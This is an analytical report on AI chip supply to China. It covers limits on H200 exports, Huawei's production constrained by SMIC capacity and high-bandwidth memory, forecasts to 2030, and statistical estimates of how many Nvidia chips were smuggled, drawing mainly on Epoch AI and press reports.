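In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The only substantial deliveries on record came in the quarter that ended on 25 October, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

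Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. The server price from a year earlier works out to about $37,000 a chip, including the rest of the machine and the dealer's profit. If Nvidia charged between $25,000 and $37,000 each, it sold between 65,000 and 96,000 chips, or at most about 0.1 million H100e.

This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since the end of 2020, so the chips should have needed the same licences, and Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that they arrived before July. Perhaps Nvidia or a distributor still owns them and Nvidia has not yet booked the sale. The number may also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people. If it is right, the stockpile equals more than a quarter of all the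 compute in China at the end of 2025, and neither bloc is using it.

| Period | Main legal chip | What reached China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | A800, H800 | most of about 240,000 H100e |
| November 2023 to 2025 | H20 | about 220,000 H100e |
| First half of 2026 | H200 | "very few", according to BIS |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | H200 | about 65,000 to 96,000 H100e, from $2.4 billion of sales |
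| Since November 2026 | RTX Pro 5500 | several thousand cards expected by the end of 2026 |

### After Nvidia's halt

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Indian Express. If hundreds of thousands of H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more. The politics had also turned against the sales. Jensen Huang, their most prominent advocate, had left the company the week before over a personal scandal that drew attention to smuggling. The day before Kress spoke, BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies that rent American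 chips abroad.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a more stable relationship, but AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official account. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would repeat the H200 policy with the next generation of chips. Current policy is unchanged, and any such sale would depend on who is president in January 2029.

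The trade truce between the two countries, which runs until 10 January 2027, is a more immediate constraint. Washington had an understanding with Beijing that it would hold off new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule, so the limits on chips could change in either direction when the two sides negotiate an extension.

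Congress is pushing for tighter limits. The AI Overwatch Act would let it block chip exports to adversaries, and the version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would also ban Blackwell sales to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to verify the location of their advanced processors and report diversion. Congress may attach it to the annual defence bill in December, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Huang was back as chief executive when he testified to the Senate on 3 December, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that both bills have support in both parties. H200 sales are more likely to resume under him than they were under Kress, but he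 would need approval from both Beijing and Washington.

For now, the RTX Pro 5500 is the main chip that both governments accept, and Nvidia cannot make enough. The Indian Express reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* that the three companies ordered more than 3 million and that total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million. Nvidia expects to deliver about 700,000 by the end of 2027, Stockton reports in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. Since the card needs no licence, its TPP should be below 4,800, or 0.3 H100e. The 700,000 cards would then add at most 210,000 H100e, about as much as the H20s did.

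## How many AI chips China can make itself

Chinese chipmakers are adding far more compute in 2026 than legal imports are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100e over the year and assumes that it accounts for about 80% of domestic production, which implies about 1.1 million H100e for the whole country. Nvidia will make about 23 million.

China's output of AI compute is the number of chips it finishes multiplied by the performance of each. The scarcest input, whether logic dies, memory or packaging, limits the number of chips, so a company with dies for three million chips and memory for one million can finish only one million. In 2026 the scarcest input in China is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which American rules bar foreign suppliers from selling there. Controls on chipmaking machines mostly lower the performance of each chip and the share of chips that work.

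### Logic dies without the best machines

Foundries use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In 2023 it also barred sales to China of the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous type. Sales of older DUV machines remained legal, and Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026.

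SMIC uses these machines to make 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing the same layer several times. This is slow, and there is a limit to how small it can make the circuitry. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

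The extra exposures also ruin more chips. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Yield falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield is e^(−DA), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, D is about 0.0026 per square millimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

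The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks the higher yield is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, even though they made it slower than the 910C.

Huawei could avoid the problem for two years because it had dies from TSMC. American rules forbid foreign foundries to make advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, but Huawei ordered through another company, Sophgo. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, and that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed only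 2.5 million, so it could have built all of them without SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. The Ascend 950 is therefore the first real test of how well SMIC can make large AI chips in volume.

SMIC appears to have enough advanced capacity to make the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at a 35% yield about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making 1.07 million would therefore take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity, which Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate at 60,000 wafers a month.

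Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this limited capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. It may affect smaller designers more than Huawei. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre logic, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026), and it also makes phone processors. A small designer whose chips use ordinary memory doesn't need HBM, but it still needs manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

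SMIC's results don't show how tight its 7-nanometre capacity is. Its lines ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said most of the growth came from chips other than CPUs and GPUs.

### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, piled up and wired together vertically. One bad die or connection can spoil the whole stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the world market. BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total stockpile at 13 million.

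Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile remains by assuming that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or about 10.4 million. The Ascends that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. Each Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so the remaining 2.8 million are enough for about 280,000 chips, allowing for similar losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stock in 2026.

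After that, Huawei depends on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but no Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by the end of the year.

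Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, two people told Reuters, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026. At those yields, these wafers would produce about as much usable memory as 11,000 wafers at SK Hynix.

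Export controls explain only part of this. The United States restricts some of the tools for making HBM, such as the newest machines for bonding the stacks, but older machines can do the same work more slowly. Patel and colleagues write that Japanese suppliers still sell CXMT leading equipment for the vertical wiring, and that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. When the United States tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order more.

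CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. Prices for ordinary memory have risen so much that its main business had a gross margin of almost 85% in the first half of 2026. CXMT gives up some of that profit with every wafer it moves to HBM, and most of the HBM it makes fails. Beijing can push CXMT to make the switch anyway, and a packaging plant for HBM in Shanghai is due by the end of the year.

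Packaging is a smaller problem. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and packaging tools are easier to buy than lithography machines. Packaging will matter more from 2027 because Huawei plans to get most of its performance gains by putting more silicon into each package, so each failed package will waste more dies and memory.

### Huawei's output in 2026

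Epoch AI adds up the memory Huawei can get from each source and works out how many chips that memory supports. The last two columns below use the chips' rated speeds, about 0.5 H100e for an Ascend 950 and just under 0.8 for a 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 330,000 |
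| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.6 | 870,000 |

The total matches Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 to within rounding. Chips with foreign HBM account for more than 40% of it, and those with Chinese HBM for only about 14%. Huawei's unit count nearly doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but its compute rises by only about two-thirds because the 950 is slower than the 910C.

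The 950PR makes up half the units and lets Huawei avoid the HBM shortage. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. That is tolerable for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves. The 950PR is poorly suited to writing the answer, which depends on fast memory, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage.

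Outside analysts disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei describes it as HBM of its own design, and Tom's Hardware also calls it HBM. Epoch AI concludes from a purported photo that the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM and is probably more like LPDDR, the kind used in phones. Epoch AI's reading fits better with the fact that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume.

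For the same reason, the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. If Huawei made none of them, its output would fall to about 750,000 H100e, a little over 3% of Nvidia's instead of just under 4%.

Nvidia makes about 5.9 million chips in 2026, nearly four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip counts as about 3.9 H100e, between six and seven times as much as the average Ascend, so Nvidia's output has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output. The smuggling numbers are the weakest part of the estimate because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It calls them "highly speculative".

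### To 2028 and 2030

Huawei has moved up the launch of its Ascend 960 chips. The 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The previous roadmap scheduled the 960 for the end of that year. The 960 should have 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300, according to the Russian-language article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). The article adds that Huawei's new HBM design bonds whole wafers together, which requires very precise alignment and could lower yields.

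Using that much memory is a problem for a company short of HBM. If Huawei doubles performance with each generation, as it plans, the 960 will perform about 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's central guess for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra in 2028 is 38,000 trillion, with 256 gigabytes of memory. Rubin Ultra would perform more than nine times as many operations as the 960 with slightly less memory.

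Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's position to improve very little, even though China's HBM production will grow quickly. Its projection for 2028 counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out smuggled memory and the 950PR. On that basis, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 the HBM ratio falls to 11 but the ratio of compute per gigabyte rises to 9, so Nvidia would still make about 100 times as much compute, with close to 100 million H100e against just under 1 million for Huawei. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, Huawei does somewhat better, with 3.2% of Nvidia's output.

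Even smuggling on a huge scale would not close the gap. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Reaching even that number would require SMIC to supply enough dies. The 960 doubles the 950's performance on the same SMIC process, so it should need about twice the silicon, or four 400-square-millimetre dies. At a 35% yield, making 11 million 960s would take more than 70,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's entire advanced capacity at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Logic dies would become the bottleneck at about that point unless yields improved or Huawei's own planned factories, which Patel and colleagues expected to become large, started producing advanced chips.

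Epoch AI optimistically assumes that in 2030 Chinese companies will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and put 30% of them into HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, equal to 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation is rough because it relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications.

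Huawei's plan for the years after that is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. It already does this in a phone chip. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic made on a much better process. Stacking is harder with large dies, because both layers have to work. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. American controls don't cover most of the bonding machines for two layers, but they cover some of the tools needed for three or more.

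China's long-run capacity also depends on whether it can keep buying DUV machines. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China could come close to matching the United States in AI chipmaking, or match it, within a decade if it keeps importing about 90 immersion DUV machines a year. The MATCH Act, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill in December 2026, would stop most of these sales and end the servicing of machines already in China.

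Opponents say a ban would also cut the supply of older chips used worldwide and cost ASML revenue that pays for research. They also warn that Chinese firms could take the unserviced machines apart and copy them. A ban would have little effect on Huawei's output before 2028, because Chinese factories already have more than 300 DUV machines and HBM is the tighter limit.

### Other forecasts

Forecasts of Huawei's output differ mostly in which memory they count. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and thought Huawei could not make 1 million chips in 2026 without more. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's higher total comes almost entirely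 from leftover HBM and from the 950PR, which uses slower memory.

They also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. The estimate assumes that all of China's leading-edge logic capacity goes to Ascends, so it sets an upper limit on how much the HBM controls could have reduced Huawei's output.

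McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in December 2025, gives two cases. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and its compute falls from just under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. In the aggressive case, it makes twice as many chips, and its compute falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is halfway between the two cases for 2026. McGuire supports strict controls and used these numbers to argue against selling H200s to China, but his assumptions about Huawei's production were generous by the standards of the time.

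Bernstein is much more optimistic about China. It expects Chinese supply of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028 and the limits on logic and HBM to ease, according to Zuhair's *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. This forecast doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's, because Bernstein compares China's output with what Chinese companies will buy, while Epoch AI compares it with what Nvidia makes.

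### Most of the Chinese market, a few percent of Nvidia's output

China's own chips already meet most of the demand in its market. TrendForce forecasts that domestic suppliers will have 79% of the country's AI server market in 2026. Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but gives no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

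These claims are compatible with Chinese output being a few percent of Nvidia's, because the Chinese market is small and Chinese chips are expensive for the compute they deliver. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones do. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an Ascend 950DT, if the 950DT costs $20,000. A Chinese cloud industry that spent its whole chip budget on Ascends would get about 4% as much compute as the American one (1 / (7 × 3.4)), even though domestic suppliers had met all of its demand.

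Demand here means what companies buy at current prices, and Chinese companies would clearly buy more if they could. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their chip prices by 20 to 50% in 2026 as memory became more expensive. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home. McGuire thinks the shortage will get worse, since the compute needed to train leading models grows much faster than Chinese production. The surplus that Bernstein forecasts by 2028 is possible if Chinese companies keep their spending flat, but they could still have less compute than their American rivals.

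Other Chinese designers are growing quickly too. Cambricon's revenue doubled to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million) in the first half of 2026, and Moore Threads' rose 147% to 1.74 billion yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could sell chips with it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. These designers use the same memory and foundry as Huawei, so some of their growth reduces Huawei's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

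### Software and training on Ascend chips

A chip's rated speed is an upper limit, and software determines how close a developer gets to it. Nvidia's CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI work on its chips, is more than ten years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and badly documented, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is nearly 80% of the H100's. If all Ascend chips fell equally short of their ratings, Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 would do the work of fewer than 700,000.

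Large training runs also depend on the links between chips, and Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD will join 8,192, but they cannot all communicate at full speed at once, so programmers have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. The roughly 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 such systems.

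Ascend chips had a poor record in training up to 2025. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. The first of them reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. Huawei has trained its own models, but the runs it has disclosed used only several thousand chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

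This handicap should shrink somewhat. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by fixing problems that leading AI companies ran into, and Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to help Huawei do the same with CANN. Huawei has made many parts of CANN open source, and the Ascend 950 supports the programming model that CUDA relies on, which should make it easier to move existing programs to Huawei's chips. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have divided work between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips according to what each does well. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

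## How many chips reach China by smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, which is more than China imported legally and almost as much as its stock of Huawei chips. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody records smuggled chips and researchers have to infer the total from the cases that come to light. The estimate covers only finished chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out the smuggled memory in Huawei's chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

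Epoch AI counted smuggled chips at two steps, when they leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and when they reach a buyer in China (resale), and combined the counts. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two counts should give the same total.

### Chips that leave legal supply

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were diverted by collecting allegations about 2024 and 2025 from indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The alleged shipments total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out compute (111,000 H100e). The other ten cases total less than 30,000 H100e.

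The dollar amount in a criminal case can be much larger than the value of the chips that reached China. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, but prosecutors said they stopped about $100 million worth from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). For this case, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that probably arrived.

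Epoch AI discounts the larger cases for the same reason. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that Megaspeed diverted between zero and 50,000 chips. It lowers its estimate for every case by roughly another 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. Its median guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Detected chips may still have reached China, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments, which have usually arrived by then.

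Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million H100e, about twice the 530,000 that Epoch AI gets from the diversion data. Epoch AI's discounts explain most of the difference. At the midpoints of its ranges, three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, which lowers the total to about 190,000 H100e. Taking off 20% leaves about 150,000, and dividing that by 25% gives 600,000. The rest probably comes from Epoch AI's method, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input instead of multiplying midpoints.

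| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 H100e) | Total after discounts (150,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 33% | 850,000 | 450,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the discounted totals at detection rates of 80% and 10%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, for which there is very little direct evidence. Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note. The median is about the same in both, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

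### Sellers inside China

Selling restricted American chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise them and journalists can count the dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

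Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Typical values of about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000. Its final estimate for 2024, which also draws on the diversion data, is 169,000 chips.

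The estimate is weakest on the number of chips per dealer, where the top of the range is about sixty times the bottom. The data for 2025 are worse because journalists published fewer counts of dealers, though they did find some very large sellers. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, while the US government was blocking H20 exports to China, and that one dealer sold almost $400 million of them.

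The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, so a draw of 2 million from either one raises the average much more than a draw of 200,000 lowers it.

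Averaging also narrows the interval, on the assumption that the two methods make independent errors. But the methods share some evidence. Several cases appear in both databases, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Two earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, also estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used their figure as the starting point for its estimate of 2025.

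| H100e smuggled (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | starts from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47% above ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% above the earlier estimates in number of chips. Most of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed more were H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report support Epoch AI's view, since both describe large numbers of B200s, a Blackwell chip.

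The similar chip counts are weaker confirmation than they look, because Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS work. All three estimates depend on much the same guesses about the number of dealers and how much each sells.

### Customs records and court cases

Trade statistics provide a check independent of dealers and indictments. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion, which Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* places the pattern between April 2024 and June 2025.

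Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a manufacturer's price of about $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of the median estimate. If Chinese customs recorded resale prices, which can be up to twice as high, the number would be closer to 100,000. This makes the lowest totals in the detection table less likely, since Malaysia alone would account for most of the smuggling if they were right. But the evidence is indirect. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may be the ones in the Supermicro case.

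That case is the best documented of the large ones. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to The Vanguard's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November. The third defendant, a sales manager in Taiwan, is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

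The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia did not check. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* says the American and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia has defended its data centres as legitimate. If none of the missing chips reached China, the discounted total of known cases would fall from 150,000 to about 110,000 H100e, and the estimate at a 25% detection rate would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000.

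Searches of public records find only a tiny part of the flow. C4ADS (2026), an American research nonprofit, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data for 2023 to 2025 that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through other Asian countries. They were worth a total of $13.4 million, less than 1% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records. C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying just 56 restricted chips.

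### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found signs of Blackwell chips in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips such as the H100.

Before training begins, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. The chip divides this job among its processing units, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many units it has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 units, Blackwell B-series chips 148 and Blackwell GB-series chips 152. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few almost untouched. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of chip layout and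 starting value for one that reproduced these nearly unchanged weights.

They then tested 469 rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of the rows, 445 of them to the last bit, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). An H100 could not reproduce them. Soha adds that DePue says unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but no outside group has repeated all the tests on physical chips.

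The study that linked six Chinese AI models to Nvidia Blackwell chips shows which type of chip created each model's starting weights. It doesn't prove that the same chips did the training, and its findings "do not establish where the chips were located" (The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). A Chinese developer could have used smuggled Blackwells in China or rented the same type of chip in Malaysia, where Nvidia can sell them. The researchers also tried to estimate how many chips each developer used but have little confidence in the results, so the study provides no reliable estimate of the volume of smuggling.

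American officials claim to know more about where the chips are. One told Reuters in February that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Blackwells inside China would almost certainly be smuggled, since the United States has not approved their sale there. In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. His accusation fits the study, which found the GB-series pattern in Moonshot's models, but neither official published evidence.

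The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and StepFun all matched Hopper chips rather than Blackwells.

### Can smuggling keep up with the frontier?

Smuggling has so far grown about as fast as the world's supply of compute. The world added about 12 million H100e in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 smuggled H100e is 4% of that, up from about 3% in 2024. The number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, but the compute in them tripled because smugglers switched to faster chips.

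To keep a 4% share of the roughly 30 million H100e the world adds in 2026, smugglers would have to move 1.2 million H100e. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 counts as about 3.9 H100e, so this would be about 310,000 chips, only 10% more than in 2025. So the number of chips smugglers can move is not an obvious limit, as long as they can get the newest ones.

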